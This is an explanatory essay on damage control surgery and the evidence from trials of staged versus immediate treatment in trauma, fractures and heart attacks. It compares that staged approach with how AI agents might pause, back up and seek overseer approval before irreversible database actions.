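# Staged Commitment in High-Stakes AI Decisions: Lessons from Damage Control Surgery

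## How damage control surgery works, and what staging means for an AI agent

Damage control surgery treats people so badly hurt or ill that an immediate full repair would probably kill them. Surgeons first perform a short operation that only stops bleeding and contamination (the spillage of bowel contents, bile or urine into the abdomen). The patient then goes to intensive care, where staff restore body temperature, circulation and clotting. Surgeons complete the repair in a later operation. The conventional alternative, definitive surgery, repairs everything and closes the wound in one operation.

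The general form of the idea is staged commitment, which means taking a limited, recoverable action first and putting off the irreversible one until set conditions hold. This is appealing for AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task by calling tools that read or change things outside the model, because mistakes such as deleting the wrong records or paying the wrong account may be impossible to undo. Whether agents and the people responsible for them would benefit from ordering risky decisions as trauma surgeons do depends a good deal on why surgeons adopted that order.

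### One patient, two operations

*Managing the Open Abdomen in Damage Control Surgery* (Milne, Rambhajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a man of 32 who reached hospital with gunshot wounds to the abdomen, chest, arm and face. His blood pressure was 61/40 and his pulse 142. His blood was markedly acidic, with a pH of 7.1 (about 7.4 is normal). The surgeons took him to the operating room expecting to do the minimum. They removed two litres of blood from the abdomen and packed eight surgical sponges around a deeply torn liver until the bleeding stopped. They stitched two holes in the stomach and tied off the torn small bowel to stop it leaking. They also found a tear in the diaphragm, the muscle beneath the lungs, but did not repair it. Then they clipped the skin shut and ended the operation.

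He received red cells and plasma in intensive care. A scan showed no bleeding in the brain and no sign of continued bleeding in the abdomen. Over 48 hours his temperature, acidity, clotting and haemoglobin returned to normal. The surgeons then reopened the abdomen, took out the sponges, undid the ties, trimmed and stitched the bowel, repaired the diaphragm and closed the abdominal wall. Bile leaked from the liver for a week. Ten months later he had no sign of a hernia.

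He did well, but many such patients do not. *Abbreviated laparotomy and planned reoperation for critically injured patients* (1992) describes an early series of 200 patients from Houston. About half died before the planned second operation, most of them within two hours of the first.

His treatment contains all the parts of the sequence. The short operation was the first stage. The sponges, ties and clips were temporary measures, which somebody must later remove or replace. The 48 hours in intensive care were the holding period. The repair and closure were the final action, which completes the work and can't be fully undone. Surgeons number the phases a little differently. *Damage control surgery in emergency general surgery* (Risinger and Smith, 2023) lists five: resuscitation before surgery (phase 0), the short operation (1), intensive care (2), the return for repair (3) and closure of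 the abdominal wall (4).

Repair and closure happened together in this man, but they are numbered separately because injured bowel swells. Swelling inside a tightly closed abdomen can raise the pressure until the kidneys and lungs fail, a condition called abdominal compartment syndrome. As reports of it multiplied in the 1990s, surgeons began leaving the abdomen open under a temporary cover, which created a new deadline for closing it. *History of the Innovation of Damage Control for Management of Trauma Patients* (Roberts, Ball and colleagues, 2017) reports that with the early covers, bowel stuck to the abdominal wall if the wound stayed open beyond 10 to 15 days, making normal closure impossible. The patient then lived with a large hernia until surgeons could rebuild the wall, 6 to 12 months after leaving hospital.

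Surgeons commonly return the patient to the operating room within one to three days. *Abdominal damage control surgery and reconstruction* (Godat, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) gives a range of 6 to 72 hours and cites a survey in which most trauma surgeons waited about 24 hours. *An outcome prediction model for exsanguinating patients with blunt abdominal trauma* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2014) describes a return at 48 to 72 hours. The range is wide because the timing depends on the patient's recovery.

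### Why a long operation is dangerous

The tear in the diaphragm was in plain view and needed only stitches. Leaving it makes sense once one follows what happens to a bleeding patient on the operating table. Cosic, Roberts and Stelfox (2014), in *Efficacy and safety of damage control in experimental animal models of injury*, set out the classic account:

1. Repairing every injured organ takes a long time, and the patient often goes on losing blood throughout.
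2. Less blood reaches the tissues. Cells short of oxygen switch to a form of metabolism that produces lactic acid, so the blood turns acidic, and the body cools.
3. The team replaces the lost volume. If it uses salt solutions, which contain neither clotting factors nor platelets, it dilutes what clotting capacity the patient has left.
4. Blood that no longer clots oozes from surfaces that no surgeon can stitch, and the new loss starts the chain again.

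Cold and acidity also make the clotting failure worse, so surgeons call the combination a "lethal triad" or a vicious cycle. The operation itself worsens all three problems. An open abdomen loses heat and fluid, anaesthesia and cold infusions lower the temperature further, and each extra hour allows more bleeding. In the Houston series, patients' temperature averaged 32.1 °C and their pH averaged 7.09 once surgeons had controlled the main bleeding.

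In *'Damage control'* (1993), the paper that named the method, survivors of the short first operation warmed from an average of 33.2 °C to 37.7 °C during about 32 hours in intensive care. Their second operation then lasted 4.3 hours on average. Under the older approach, surgeons would have done much of that work in the first operation, while the patient was still at about 33 °C. For this reason, Waibel and Rotondo, in *Damage control surgery*, discourage operating on such patients for more than 90 minutes.

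Later research has revised this account of the order of events. Capponi and Rostagno (2025), in *Trauma-Induced Coagulopathy*, call the lethal triad outdated, at least as an explanation of how clotting failure begins. Between 25 and 35 percent of injured civilians already have measurable clotting failure when they reach the emergency department, often before they are significantly cold or acidic. The main trigger appears to be shock, in which too little blood flows through the tissues, combined with the injury itself. When blood flow is too low, the lining of the blood vessels activates protein C, a natural anticoagulant that disables clotting factors and speeds the breakdown of clots. Correcting the acidity alone does not always restore clotting. *Indications to perform damage control surgery in pediatric trauma*, a review of operations on children, likewise describes cold and acidity more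 as amplifiers of clotting failure than as independent causes. *Predictive factors of mortality in damage control surgery for abdominal trauma* adds low blood calcium to the triad and calls the result a "lethal diamond".

A short operation is still justified, because uncontrolled bleeding prolongs the shock. But treatment doesn't divide neatly into surgeons stopping the bleeding and intensive care then correcting the blood. In his lecture *From Idea to Impact*, Rotondo, one of the method's originators, describes a move from sequential treatment to resuscitation during surgery, with blood products in place of large volumes of salt solution. Roberts and colleagues think those large volumes, standard in the 1970s and 1980s, probably made every element of the cycle worse. If they are right, the treatment of the time caused part of the danger that staging was meant to address.

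### A discredited technique with a new name

Packing a bleeding liver and coming back later was an old practice with a bad reputation. Roberts and colleagues trace it to 1902. Surgeons in the Second World War condemned it after seeing severe bleeding when they removed the packs, and abscesses where the packs had been. By the Vietnam War, many surgeons saw packing as a sign of poor skill. Surgeons in Detroit revived it cautiously, using it in 3 of 637 liver operations between 1968 and 1973. The practice gained a rationale with the discovery that many of these patients were dying of failed clotting, which even skilful stitching could not fix.

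*Management of the major coagulopathy with onset during laparotomy* (Stone, Strom and Mullins, 1983) was the turning point. It describes 31 patients whose blood stopped clotting during abdominal surgery. For the first 14, the surgeons replaced blood and completed the operation, and one patient lived. For the next 17, they stopped as fast as they could, packed the abdomen, closed it under tension and operated again 15 to 69 hours later, once clotting had recovered, and 11 patients lived. Because the second group was treated later, other improvements in care may explain some of the difference.

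Ten years later Michael Rotondo, William Schwab and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania named the approach and defined its stages. Schwab had been an officer in the US Navy, where damage control means a ship's capacity to absorb damage and continue its mission. Surgeons soon extended the method to the chest, the limbs and the major blood vessels, and then beyond injury to abdominal infections. Some armies now organise care around it, with forward teams stopping the bleeding and hospitals in the rear doing the repair. Rotondo says the method spread quickly because the technique was simple, the catastrophe it addressed was obvious, and the patients could not wait for randomised trials. Surgeons therefore adopted it well before they had controlled evidence.

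### The same order of steps in a database

A language model on its own produces text. In an agent, the model issues a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this query" or "send this message". Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next call. These calls can edit a database, send an email or start a card payment (Kaffes, *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*). An overseer is a person or team with authority to approve, halt or reverse what the agent does.

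A wrong answer in a chat does little harm if the user notices it and moves on. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts this with an agent's errors, which persist outside the conversation, and points out that an early irreversible step leaves fewer corrections available later. Tool calls vary in how reversible they are. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a governance proposal for military agents, would score each one from 0 for fully reversible, such as a query that only reads a database, to 1 for fully irreversible, such as transmitting authorisation to release a weapon. Much ordinary work falls in between. Some of it is compensable, which means that its effects can be offset but not erased, as when a refund offsets a charge to a customer's card.

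Suppose an agent has the job of repairing an online shop's order database, where a faulty program has been writing duplicate and garbled rows. The surgical order of steps translates roughly like this:

| Stage | Injured patient | Order database |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Stop the bleeding and spillage | Pause all writes, then take a complete copy |
| Holding period | Restore warmth, circulation and clotting | Find the faulty program, try the repair on the copy, refer doubtful rows to the overseer |
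| Final action | Repair the organs and close the abdomen | Delete the bad rows and reopen the database |
| Temporary measures to remove | Sponges, ties, clips | The pause on writes, the copy |

Pausing writes is the counterpart of stopping the bleeding, because the faulty program would otherwise keep adding bad rows while the agent worked. Like leaving the abdomen open, it has a drawback, since the shop can take no orders until somebody lifts the pause. The copy has no good surgical equivalent, because a surgeon cannot duplicate the patient's bowel in case the repair goes wrong. An agent can often make a dangerous step recoverable by preparing for it. Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that a file deleted from a disk with no backup is gone, so the means of recovery has to exist before the mistake.

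*Parallax* (2026) builds this preparation into the software around the agent, which takes a snapshot before any file deletion, overwrite, configuration change or database write. The paper claims that no action within the system's own domain is then truly irreversible. That is too strong if it covers consequences as well as stored data. If the agent deletes genuine orders and the warehouse cancels the shipments, restoring the data does not reinstate them. Restoring the snapshot after the shop reopens would also erase every order taken since then. The paper acknowledges that sent emails and calls to outside services may be impossible to undo, and recommends human approval for such irreversible actions.

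No study appears to have tested the surgical sequence on AI agents, and the agent proposals are not based on surgery. *Parallax* names database transaction logs and filesystem journals as its precedents, and *The Controllability Trap* adapts research on safe exploration, which concerns how a learning system can try things out without doing serious harm. The comparison therefore draws on two separate literatures, and a trauma centre's survival rate is not evidence about an agent's error rate.

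### Waiting for tolerance and waiting for information

The main weakness of the comparison is that the surgeons and the agent wait for different reasons. The surgeons treating the man with the gunshot wounds knew that his diaphragm was torn and knew how to mend it, but they waited 48 hours for him to get stronger because his body could not stand more surgery. A database is usually no better able to withstand a deletion after two days. The agent's main reason to wait is to get more information, because it may be wrong: the rows that look like duplicates may be real repeat orders, or the fault may lie in a different table.

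Surgeons can monitor temperature, acidity and clotting and go ahead once they recover, but an agent needs an answer to a particular question, which it won't get just by waiting. If the agent pauses for two days and nobody examines the copy or asks the shop's staff about the doubtful rows, it will face the same decision with the same chance of error, and the shop will have lost two days of orders. If no available check could change the decision, this reason for staging does not apply.

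The division is not perfect. An agent may also have to wait until a system can tolerate a repair, as when a server close to overload cannot take a large one until traffic falls. Surgeons, too, sometimes wait for information. When part of the bowel has lost its blood supply and they cannot tell whether it will survive, they may leave the doubtful stretch in place and operate again later to check it, which they call a second look. This is a closer model for most agents than the bleeding patient, though its results have been less dramatic. Risinger and Smith report that up to half of these patients have historically needed more bowel removed at the second operation, so the second look often changed the treatment, but studies of its effect on survival are mixed. In severe abdominal infection, surgeons once reopened patients on a fixed schedule to check for remaining infection, and found none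 in as many as 66 percent of those operations. They have largely given up the schedule and now mostly reoperate when the patient's condition gives them a reason to.

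## Does staging save lives after abdominal injury or infection?

Surgeons came to believe in staging largely because of two small comparisons. In the first, by Stone and colleagues, survival rose from 1 of 14 patients to 11 of 17 with staging. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about once in 400 such comparisons. A bigger worry is what else the surgeons changed between the two groups, such as how early they recognised the clotting failure.

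*'Damage control'* covers 46 patients with penetrating abdominal wounds who each needed more than ten units of red cells. Surgeons staged the operation in 24 patients and completed it in one session in 22. A little over half of each group survived. The famous result comes from a subgroup of 22 patients who had a major blood vessel injury and at least two injured organs. In that subgroup, 10 of 13 patients survived with staged surgery, compared with 1 of 9 with single-session surgery.

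The groups did about equally well overall, but staging did far better among the worst injured, so it must have done worse among everyone else. By subtraction, roughly 4 of the other 11 staged patients survived, compared with 11 of the other 13 who had definitive surgery. Staging may have harmed people who could have withstood a full repair, or surgeons may have staged the less badly wounded only when something else was going wrong. The paper is a retrospective review of medical records, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Together, the two favourable comparisons contain 53 patients, 30 of whom had staged operations.

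Larger series had no comparison group. A standard score based on injuries, vital signs and age predicted average survival of 57 percent for the 200 Houston patients in *Abbreviated laparotomy and planned reoperation for critically injured patients*, but fewer survived. The score doesn't account for how cold and acidotic they were, so the lower survival doesn't mean staging harmed them.

Recent series have the same gap. In *Outcomes of damage control laparotomy after trauma in low and middle-income countries*, Makhadi, Baloyi and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of 914 patients who had damage control laparotomy (laparotomy is surgery that opens the abdomen), of whom 327 died. The pooled death rate was 32 percent in South African studies and 54 percent in studies from other countries. These figures don't show how many of the 914 would have lived if they had had a full repair instead.

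### Why ordinary hospital records mislead

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, searched for randomised trials comparing damage control with immediate definitive repair. The search ran to December 2012, almost thirty years after Stone's paper. Cochrane's *Surgery for unstable trauma patients* reports that the search found 2,551 records but no such trials, finished or pending.

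There were, however, many cohort studies, which follow patients whose surgeons chose their treatment in the ordinary way. In *Evidence for use of damage control surgery and damage control interventions*, Roberts, Bobrovitz and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 of them, covering 8,160 patients. Thirty-three of the studies came from a single hospital each, and only five collected all their data prospectively. The reviewers considered the effectiveness of damage control uncertain and advised surgeons to use it only where definitive surgery is not a realistic option.

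More cohorts of this kind would not settle the matter, because of confounding by indication. This is a bias that arises when sicker patients are given one treatment, so that its results look worse (or better) than the treatment deserves. Suppose that staging really does help. Among very unstable patients it cuts the death rate from 70 to 50 percent, and among steadier patients from 10 to 5 percent. Surgeons stage most of the unstable patients and few of the steady ones. With 200 invented patients, the results look like this:

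| Invented patients | Deaths after staged surgery | Deaths after definitive surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Very unstable | 40 of 80 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Steadier | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 41 of 100 (41%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

If surgeons had staged all 200 operations, 55 patients would have died, compared with 80 if they had staged none. But anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that staging nearly doubles the risk of death.

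Researchers try to correct for this by comparing patients of similar severity, as in the upper rows of the table. The correction works only if the records contain whatever the surgeon was reacting to. A surgeon may stop because every surface is oozing or because the anaesthetist is struggling to maintain the blood pressure, and a database may record neither. *Incidence of and factors associated with damage control laparotomy in adult patients* (2025) reports an example of the pattern. About a fifth of the patients with abdominal injuries had damage control surgery, and lower consciousness scores were associated with both having the surgery and dying.

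The bias can also make damage control look better than it is. A patient who dies halfway through a long repair may enter the records as a death under definitive surgery, even if the surgeon was about to pack the abdomen and stop.

*Damage Control Surgery in Patients with Non-traumatic Abdominal Emergencies* (2021) leaves the effect of staging on mortality unclear for abdominal emergencies other than injuries. It reports two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. One compared damage control with conventional surgery and found no significant difference in deaths. The other compared the death rate among damage control patients with the rate expected for people that ill and found it was 18 percentage points lower. If the staged patients were sicker than those who had conventional surgery, equal death rates would favor staging. But the second comparison depends on accurate predictions,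 and the Houston series gives some reason to distrust predictions about patients in this state.

Records of AI agents could mislead in the same way. If an overseer requires staging only for the riskiest database changes, staged changes may go wrong more often than the rest even if staging helps. Unlike surgeons, developers can avoid this problem by running the same task many times on identical copies of a database, with and without staging.

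### The Houston pilot trial

Between 2016 and 2019, surgeons at a large Houston trauma centre ran the first randomised trial comparing damage control with definitive surgery for abdominal injuries. They expected definitive surgery to do better because, in an earlier analysis of matched patients, 55 percent of those who had damage control died or suffered a major abdominal complication, compared with 18 percent of those who had definitive surgery. The trial would test whether that difference remained when patients were assigned at random.

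The trial randomised only patients who had one of five agreed reasons for staging about which the hospital's surgeons were undecided. The most common was acidic blood in a patient who no longer needed transfusions and no longer had low blood pressure. Others included a planned second look at the bowel and a wish to reach the scanner or intensive care sooner. A research assistant who was on call day and night asked the surgeon during each emergency operation whether any of the five reasons applied. If one did, the assistant opened a sealed envelope that assigned the patient to one operation or the other.

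Patients who needed packing to stop bleeding, or who were still unstable at the end of the operation, could not enter the trial because the surgeons had already agreed to stage those cases. The man with the torn liver described earlier would have been ineligible, as would most of the patients for whom surgeons invented damage control.

The trial included only 39 of 489 eligible patients undergoing emergency abdominal surgery, with 18 assigned to damage control and 21 to definitive surgery. Within 30 days, 7 patients (33 percent) in the definitive surgery group had died, compared with none in the damage control group. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in about one in a hundred trials.

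Several details make this result less decisive than it looks. The definitive group was worse off from the start. Its median injury severity score was 34, against 29 in the damage control group, and its patients had typically received eight units of red cells before allocation rather than six. With only 39 patients, randomisation can't be relied on to even out such differences. Five of the seven deaths followed a decision to switch to comfort care because of other injuries or complications, and an independent safety board that reviewed the deaths did not think the choice of operation had directly caused them. The difference would also have lost statistical significance if two of the 18 damage control patients had died.

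The trial's main outcome was either death or a major abdominal complication, such as a deep infection, a leaking bowel repair or a burst wound. This was 1.71 times as common after definitive surgery (95 percent confidence interval 0.81 to 3.63), so the data were compatible with anything from a modest advantage for definitive surgery to more than three times the risk. Adjusting for injury severity and blood received reduced the ratio to 1.54.

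The investigators also ran a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a stated belief and updates it with the data. They started by assuming that benefit and harm were equally likely and that a very large effect in either direction was improbable. The updated probability that definitive surgery made death or complications more likely was 85 percent, or 66 percent after adjusting for the imbalance between the groups. Since the starting probability was 50 percent, the trial should move a neutral reader only slightly towards staging. The adjusted estimate was a 6 percent increase in risk, with a plausible range from a 20 percent reduction to a 40 percent increase.

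For these reasons the investigators called their result inconclusive. They had wanted 56 patients but closed the trial when funding ended and too few people were qualifying, partly because the hospital had already cut back its use of damage control. Even 56 would probably have been too few. They had based that target on the gap between 55 and 18 percent in the matched patients, which confounding may have inflated, and a trial would need far more people to detect a smaller difference. Although the investigators had expected to find damage control harmful, they said they would use it more freely than before until a larger trial reported.

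Later reviews add little to the evidence from those 39 patients. In *Does damage control surgery for abdominal trauma have a real impact on survival*, Altomare, Spota and colleagues (2025) included one trial and six observational studies. The trial is evidently the Houston pilot, since the Houston deaths give the same odds ratio of 0.05 in favour of damage control. In the observational studies, the odds ratio for death in the first 24 hours was 1.49 in favour of definitive surgery, but the interval ran from 0.48 to 4.68, so damage control could be associated with much lower or much higher odds of death. Major complications did not differ significantly, though the abstract prints the same odds ratio for complications in the trial and in the observational studies, which is probably a misprint. Altomare and colleagues rate the overall certainty as low and consider the superiority of damage control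 unestablished.

### Leaving the abdomen open in severe infection

The case for staging is different when the problem is infection. After closing the hole in the bowel and washing out the abdomen, the surgeon can often close the wound. Some surgeons leave it open anyway, under a dressing attached to a vacuum pump. They hope to drain inflammatory fluid before the body absorbs it, and they can easily look inside again.

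Randomised evidence is slightly better for abdominal infection than for injury, and it has not favoured planned reoperation or leaving the abdomen open. A Dutch trial compared planned reoperation with reoperation only when the patient's condition called for it, closing the abdomen between operations. Death rates did not differ, and operating only when needed cut direct medical costs by 23 percent. Another trial, conducted before 2006, randomised 40 patients with severe peritonitis (infection of the abdominal lining) to an open or a closed abdomen. The investigators stopped it at the first interim analysis because they saw no prospect of a useful answer. More patients had died in the open group, but the difference was not significant, and the mesh used in that group left the bowel exposed in a way that surgeons now avoid.

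*Open abdomen versus primary closure in the management of severe abdominal sepsis* (2025) covers five years of patients at one referral centre. It likewise reports no improvement in mortality with an open abdomen, and early complications and hernias were more common. Confounding by indication applies here too, because surgeons may have left the abdomen open in the patients they were most worried about.

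The COOL trial (Closed Or Open after Laparotomy), led by researchers at the University of Calgary, is meant to settle this. *Closed or Open Abdomen for the Management of Abdominal Sepsis*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, describes the design. The investigators plan to enrol 550 adults who have pus, stool or other bowel contents in at least two quarters of the abdomen, and either septic shock or a high severity score. During the operation, the team randomly assigns each patient to have the abdomen closed immediately with a drain or left open under a vacuum dressing. Surgeons operate again on the open group after 24 to 72 hours to close the abdomen or change the dressing. The main outcome is survival at 90 days. The investigators chose the trial's size to detect a drop of about ten percentage points from an expected death rate of 33 percent.

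COOL tests only one part of the staged sequence, whether leaving the abdomen open helps patients whose abdomens could be closed. It excludes patients with uncontrolled bleeding and those whose surgeons think a damage control operation is necessary, so even a clear result would not show whether damage control as a whole works.

COOL has been running since 2018. The pandemic slowed recruitment, and in 2022 the maker of the vacuum dressing withdrew its funding, which allowed hospitals to take part with cheaper dressings. The trial was still registered as enrolling in August 2025, and *Negative Pressure Wound Therapy* (2025), a report on open-abdomen patients, mentions continuing trouble with recruitment. No results appear to have been published since.

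### Is it fair to randomise dying patients?

Defenders of damage control attribute the lack of randomised trials to concern for patients' safety. Cosic and colleagues thought such trials unlikely for this reason and proposed reviewing animal experiments instead. In a trial, a surgeon who believes Stone's figures would have to assign half of the patients to an operation after which 13 out of 14 had died. Patients are also usually unable to consent, so the Houston team needed special permission to randomise them first and seek their agreement, or their family's, afterwards. The team also had to consult the local community before starting.

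The counter-argument is that surgeons already disagree about many of these patients. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *damage control laparotomy*, a copy of the Houston trial's registration, describes situations in which it is unclear whether to leave the abdomen open, and the choice depends on which surgeon is operating. Roberts and colleagues, in their review of the cohort studies, also cite evidence of substantial variation between trauma centres. If one surgeon would stage a case and the colleague on the next shift would not, the patient's treatment already depends more or less arbitrarily on the hospital rota, and nobody learns from it. Assigning treatment at random would be no worse for the patient, provided the surgeon on duty really is undecided.

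These arguments mostly concern different patients. Few surgeons would agree to randomise someone who is cold, no longer clotting and bleeding from a shattered liver, so the case for staging in that patient rests on physiology, the early series and the cohorts. It may still be a good case, because an effect close to the size of Stone's would be visible despite a lot of bias, but experts grade it differently. *The European guideline on management of major bleeding and coagulopathy following trauma* (2019) recommends damage control for severely injured patients in deep shock with continued bleeding and clotting failure (Grade 1B, a strong recommendation on moderate-quality evidence). *Linea Guida sulla Gestione Integrata del Trauma Maggiore* (2024), from Italy's national health institute (ISS), makes only a conditional recommendation, based on low-quality evidence, to use damage control for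 severe and persistent instability when an operation in several steps is unavoidable.

A trial seems fair and necessary for the more stable patients whose treatment surgeons disagree about, but finding enough of them is difficult. The Houston study recruited about 13 a year. At that rate, a single hospital would take more than forty years to enrol as many people as COOL plans to.

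## Trials in fractures and heart attacks: the patient's condition decides

Trauma surgeons have struggled to recruit patients for trials of staged abdominal surgery, but doctors have run larger trials of a similar choice in treating broken bones and blocked arteries. In the 1993 comparison in *'Damage control'*, staging seemed to help the worst injured patients and harm the rest. The larger trials can also test whether this pattern is real. If it is, they should favour doing the minimum first in unstable patients and finishing at once in stable ones.

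### Broken thigh bones

Surgeons usually repair a broken thigh bone by driving a metal rod, called a nail, down the hollow centre of the bone. This repair is definitive, but it takes time and causes blood loss. In someone with other serious injuries, the operation may act as a "second hit" that adds to the body's inflammatory response. The staged alternative is an external frame. The surgeon fixes pins into the bone through the skin, joins them outside the leg, and replaces the frame with a nail in a later operation. The frame is simpler to fit, but the patient needs a second operation, which may raise the risk of infection.

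*Impact of the method of initial stabilization for femoral shaft fractures* (Pape, Rixen and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial that randomised 165 patients with several injuries at ten European centres. Surgeons nailed the femur within 24 hours in 94 patients and fitted a frame first in 71. Before surgery, the investigators graded 121 patients as stable and 44 as borderline, meaning they had a raised risk of complications elsewhere in the body. Among borderline patients, the odds of acute lung injury were 6.69 times as high with immediate nailing as with a frame first, after adjustment for injury severity. An odds ratio exaggerates the difference in risk when the outcome is common. For example, if 10 percent of borderline patients with a frame had developed lung injury, this ratio would imply about 43 percent of those nailed immediately. Stable patients who were nailed immediately spent less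 time on a ventilator than those who had a frame first.

Only about 23 borderline patients had immediate nailing and 21 had a frame, so a few cases either way would change the ratio a lot. The investigators also excluded patients in unstable or critical condition, for whom the case for a frame should be strongest. The trial therefore compares only patients in good condition with borderline ones.

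Surgeons at John Hunter Hospital in Australia doubted that borderline patients needed frames. In *Borderline femur fracture patients*, Nicholas, Toth and colleagues (2011) graded 66 of the hospital's patients by the same system and compared their results with those of the European trial. The hospital had given early definitive repair to 86 percent of its 21 borderline patients, while the trial had given it to about half. None of the 21 developed acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, compared with 14 percent of the trial's borderline patients. They also had less sepsis (4.8 percent compared with 24.5 percent) and spent an average of 98 hours in intensive care rather than 436.

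Nobody assigned patients at random to one hospital or the other, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the nail. The Australian hospital's stable patients also spent less time in intensive care than the trial's, 20 hours against 165, although surgeons in the trial had nailed most stable patients early too. The Australian patients' less severe injuries explain part of that gap, but general differences in care between hospitals probably explain some of it. Those differences would affect borderline patients as well. Still, the Australian hospital was able to nail most of its borderline patients early without the high rate of lung failure that the trial would lead one to expect.

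A German trial that began in 2007 tried to answer the question in sicker patients. It admitted only people whose calculated risk of dying was between 20 and 60 percent, because the investigators reasoned that the choice of operation would matter little to people who were almost certain to live or almost certain to die. They planned to enrol 140 patients but had randomised 34 after two and a half years, when the funder stopped paying. Of the 53 patients who met the entry criteria, 19 were never enrolled, in most cases because the surgeon on duty decided against it.

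The main measure was the worst organ failure score in the 28 days after injury. It was 0.9 points higher (worse) on a 20-point scale after immediate nailing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients with a frame spent significantly longer on a ventilator and, on average, over a week longer in intensive care. If staging helps sicker patients more, these patients should have gained more from it than Pape's patients did. The trial was too small to rule that out, but its results don't support it.

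Three patients died after surgery in the German trial. Two had been randomly assigned to nailing and one to a frame. But surgeons gave both of the nailing patients a frame instead, one because the patient's circulation was highly unstable and the other because of a head injury and heavy nasal bleeding. Comparing patients by the operation they actually received would therefore put all three deaths after a frame and none after a nail. That comparison would be misleading because the surgeons chose frames for these two patients on account of their condition, which introduces confounding by indication even in a randomised trial.

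*Initial surgical management of injuries to the lower extremities*, a guideline update, nevertheless makes recommendations similar to what Pape and colleagues would suggest. It describes early definitive repair as safe in stable patients and favors damage control in unstable ones. Most of the studies supporting this advice are retrospective.

### A heart attack with shock

Much stronger evidence comes from cardiology. In a heart attack, a clot usually blocks one of the arteries that supply the heart muscle. A cardiologist threads a thin tube through the arteries to the blockage, opens it with a balloon and keeps the artery open with a stent, a small mesh tube. Many patients have other narrowed arteries that did not cause the attack. The cardiologist can treat those in the same session or later.

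The choice is hardest in cardiogenic shock, when the damaged heart pumps too little blood to keep the other organs working. Up to 80 percent of these patients have more than one diseased artery. European guidelines recommended opening all the diseased arteries at once, and the argument for doing so was reasonable, since a failing heart needs all the blood supply it can get. The argument against was that a longer procedure puts more strain on a patient already close to collapse and uses more of the contrast dye that makes the arteries visible on X-ray. The dye can harm the kidneys and adds to the volume of fluid the heart has to pump.

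The CULPRIT-SHOCK trial compared the two approaches at 83 European centres between 2013 and 2017. It randomised 706 patients to treatment of the blocked artery alone, with the option of treating the others later, or to immediate treatment of every major artery narrowed by more than 70 percent. Results after 30 days and after one year, for the patients whose data the investigators could use, were as follows:

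| Outcome | Blocked artery only | All arteries at once |
|---|---|---|
| Death or kidney replacement therapy, 30 days | 45.9% | 55.4% |
| Death, 30 days | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Death, one year | 50.0% | 56.9% |
| Repeat artery procedure, one year | 32.3% | 9.4% |
| Readmission for heart failure, one year | 5.2% | 1.2% |

The first row shows the trial's main outcome. Kidney replacement therapy means dialysis or a similar treatment. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one in that row in about one trial in a hundred. Most of the difference came from deaths. Limiting the first procedure saved roughly one life in the first month for every 12 patients treated. By one year the gap in deaths had narrowed slightly and was no longer statistically significant (relative risk 0.88, 95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.01). Death rates after the first month were similar in the two groups.

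But about a third of the patients given limited treatment had another artery procedure within the year, and 18 were readmitted with heart failure, compared with 4 in the other group. The investigators suggested that untreated arteries may have left some hearts weaker. They also pointed out that a patient who dies early cannot be readmitted, so the group with more survivors would have more readmissions for that reason alone. Better survival probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because only about 30 more patients survived the first month with limited treatment, and nearly half of them would have needed readmission to produce the gap.

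Unlike damage control surgery, the limited treatment in CULPRIT-SHOCK involves no temporary measure that forces the doctor to return by a deadline, because the stent in the blocked artery is a permanent repair. Many patients had no second stage. Only about 17 percent of those assigned to limited treatment had a planned procedure on their other arteries in the first 30 days. Many others had died, but even among patients who survived the month, fewer than a third had one. Cardiologists were supposed to decide whether to do a second procedure based on symptoms and tests for heart muscle still short of blood. The trial thus supports doing less at first and then reconsidering, but it is weak evidence for any particular way of completing treatment.

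Even so, it remains the largest randomised test of doing the minimum first in unstable patients, with 18 times as many participants as the Houston pilot trial. Unlike the Houston trial, it enrolled people in the dangerous condition that is supposed to justify staging. After the trial, the European guideline reclassified immediate treatment of all arteries in shock as not useful and possibly harmful. Guideline writers had believed, as physiology suggested, that opening every artery would help a heart short of blood, so the trial also shows the limits of reasoning from physiology alone.

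### Heart attacks without shock

The results look different in patients whose circulation is steady. *Immediate versus staged complete revascularisation in patients presenting with acute coronary syndrome* (2023) is the main report of BIOVASC, a trial at 29 hospitals in four European countries. The trial planned to treat every diseased artery in all 1,525 patients, either in the first session or with the rest left for a second session within six weeks. The main outcome combined death, heart attack, unplanned artery procedures, and stroke or similar events. *CVIT expert consensus document on primary percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI)* gives the one-year rates as 7.6 percent with immediate treatment and 9.4 percent with staged treatment. These results showed that immediate treatment was not meaningfully worse, but not that it was better.

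Most of the early difference arose while patients were waiting. At 30 days the rates were 2.2 percent with immediate treatment and 5.8 percent with staging, according to a summary by SCAI, a society of heart-catheter specialists. Over the year, 1.9 percent of the immediate group and 4.5 percent of the staged group had a new heart attack, and many of these attacks came between the first procedure and the planned second one. The untreated arteries could evidently still cause harm during the wait, and a longer wait gives them more time to do so. Deaths were rare and did not differ significantly. By two years the combined outcome was nearly equal, at 12.5 percent and 12.4 percent, although the immediate group had still had fewer heart attacks.

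The gap was much wider in MULTISTARS AMI, which enrolled 840 stable patients with the type of heart attack usually caused by a completely blocked artery. Cardiologists treated the other arteries immediately or 19 to 45 days later. *Updated Strategies in Non-Culprit Stenosis Management of Multivessel Coronary Disease* reports that within a year, 8.5 percent of the immediate group and 16.3 percent of the staged group died or had another heart attack, a stroke, an unplanned procedure or an admission for heart failure. In *Timing of Complete Revascularization with Multivessel PCI for Myocardial Infarction*, Stähli, Varbella and colleagues found similar risks of death, stroke and heart failure admission in the two groups, so the difference came from heart attacks and unplanned procedures.

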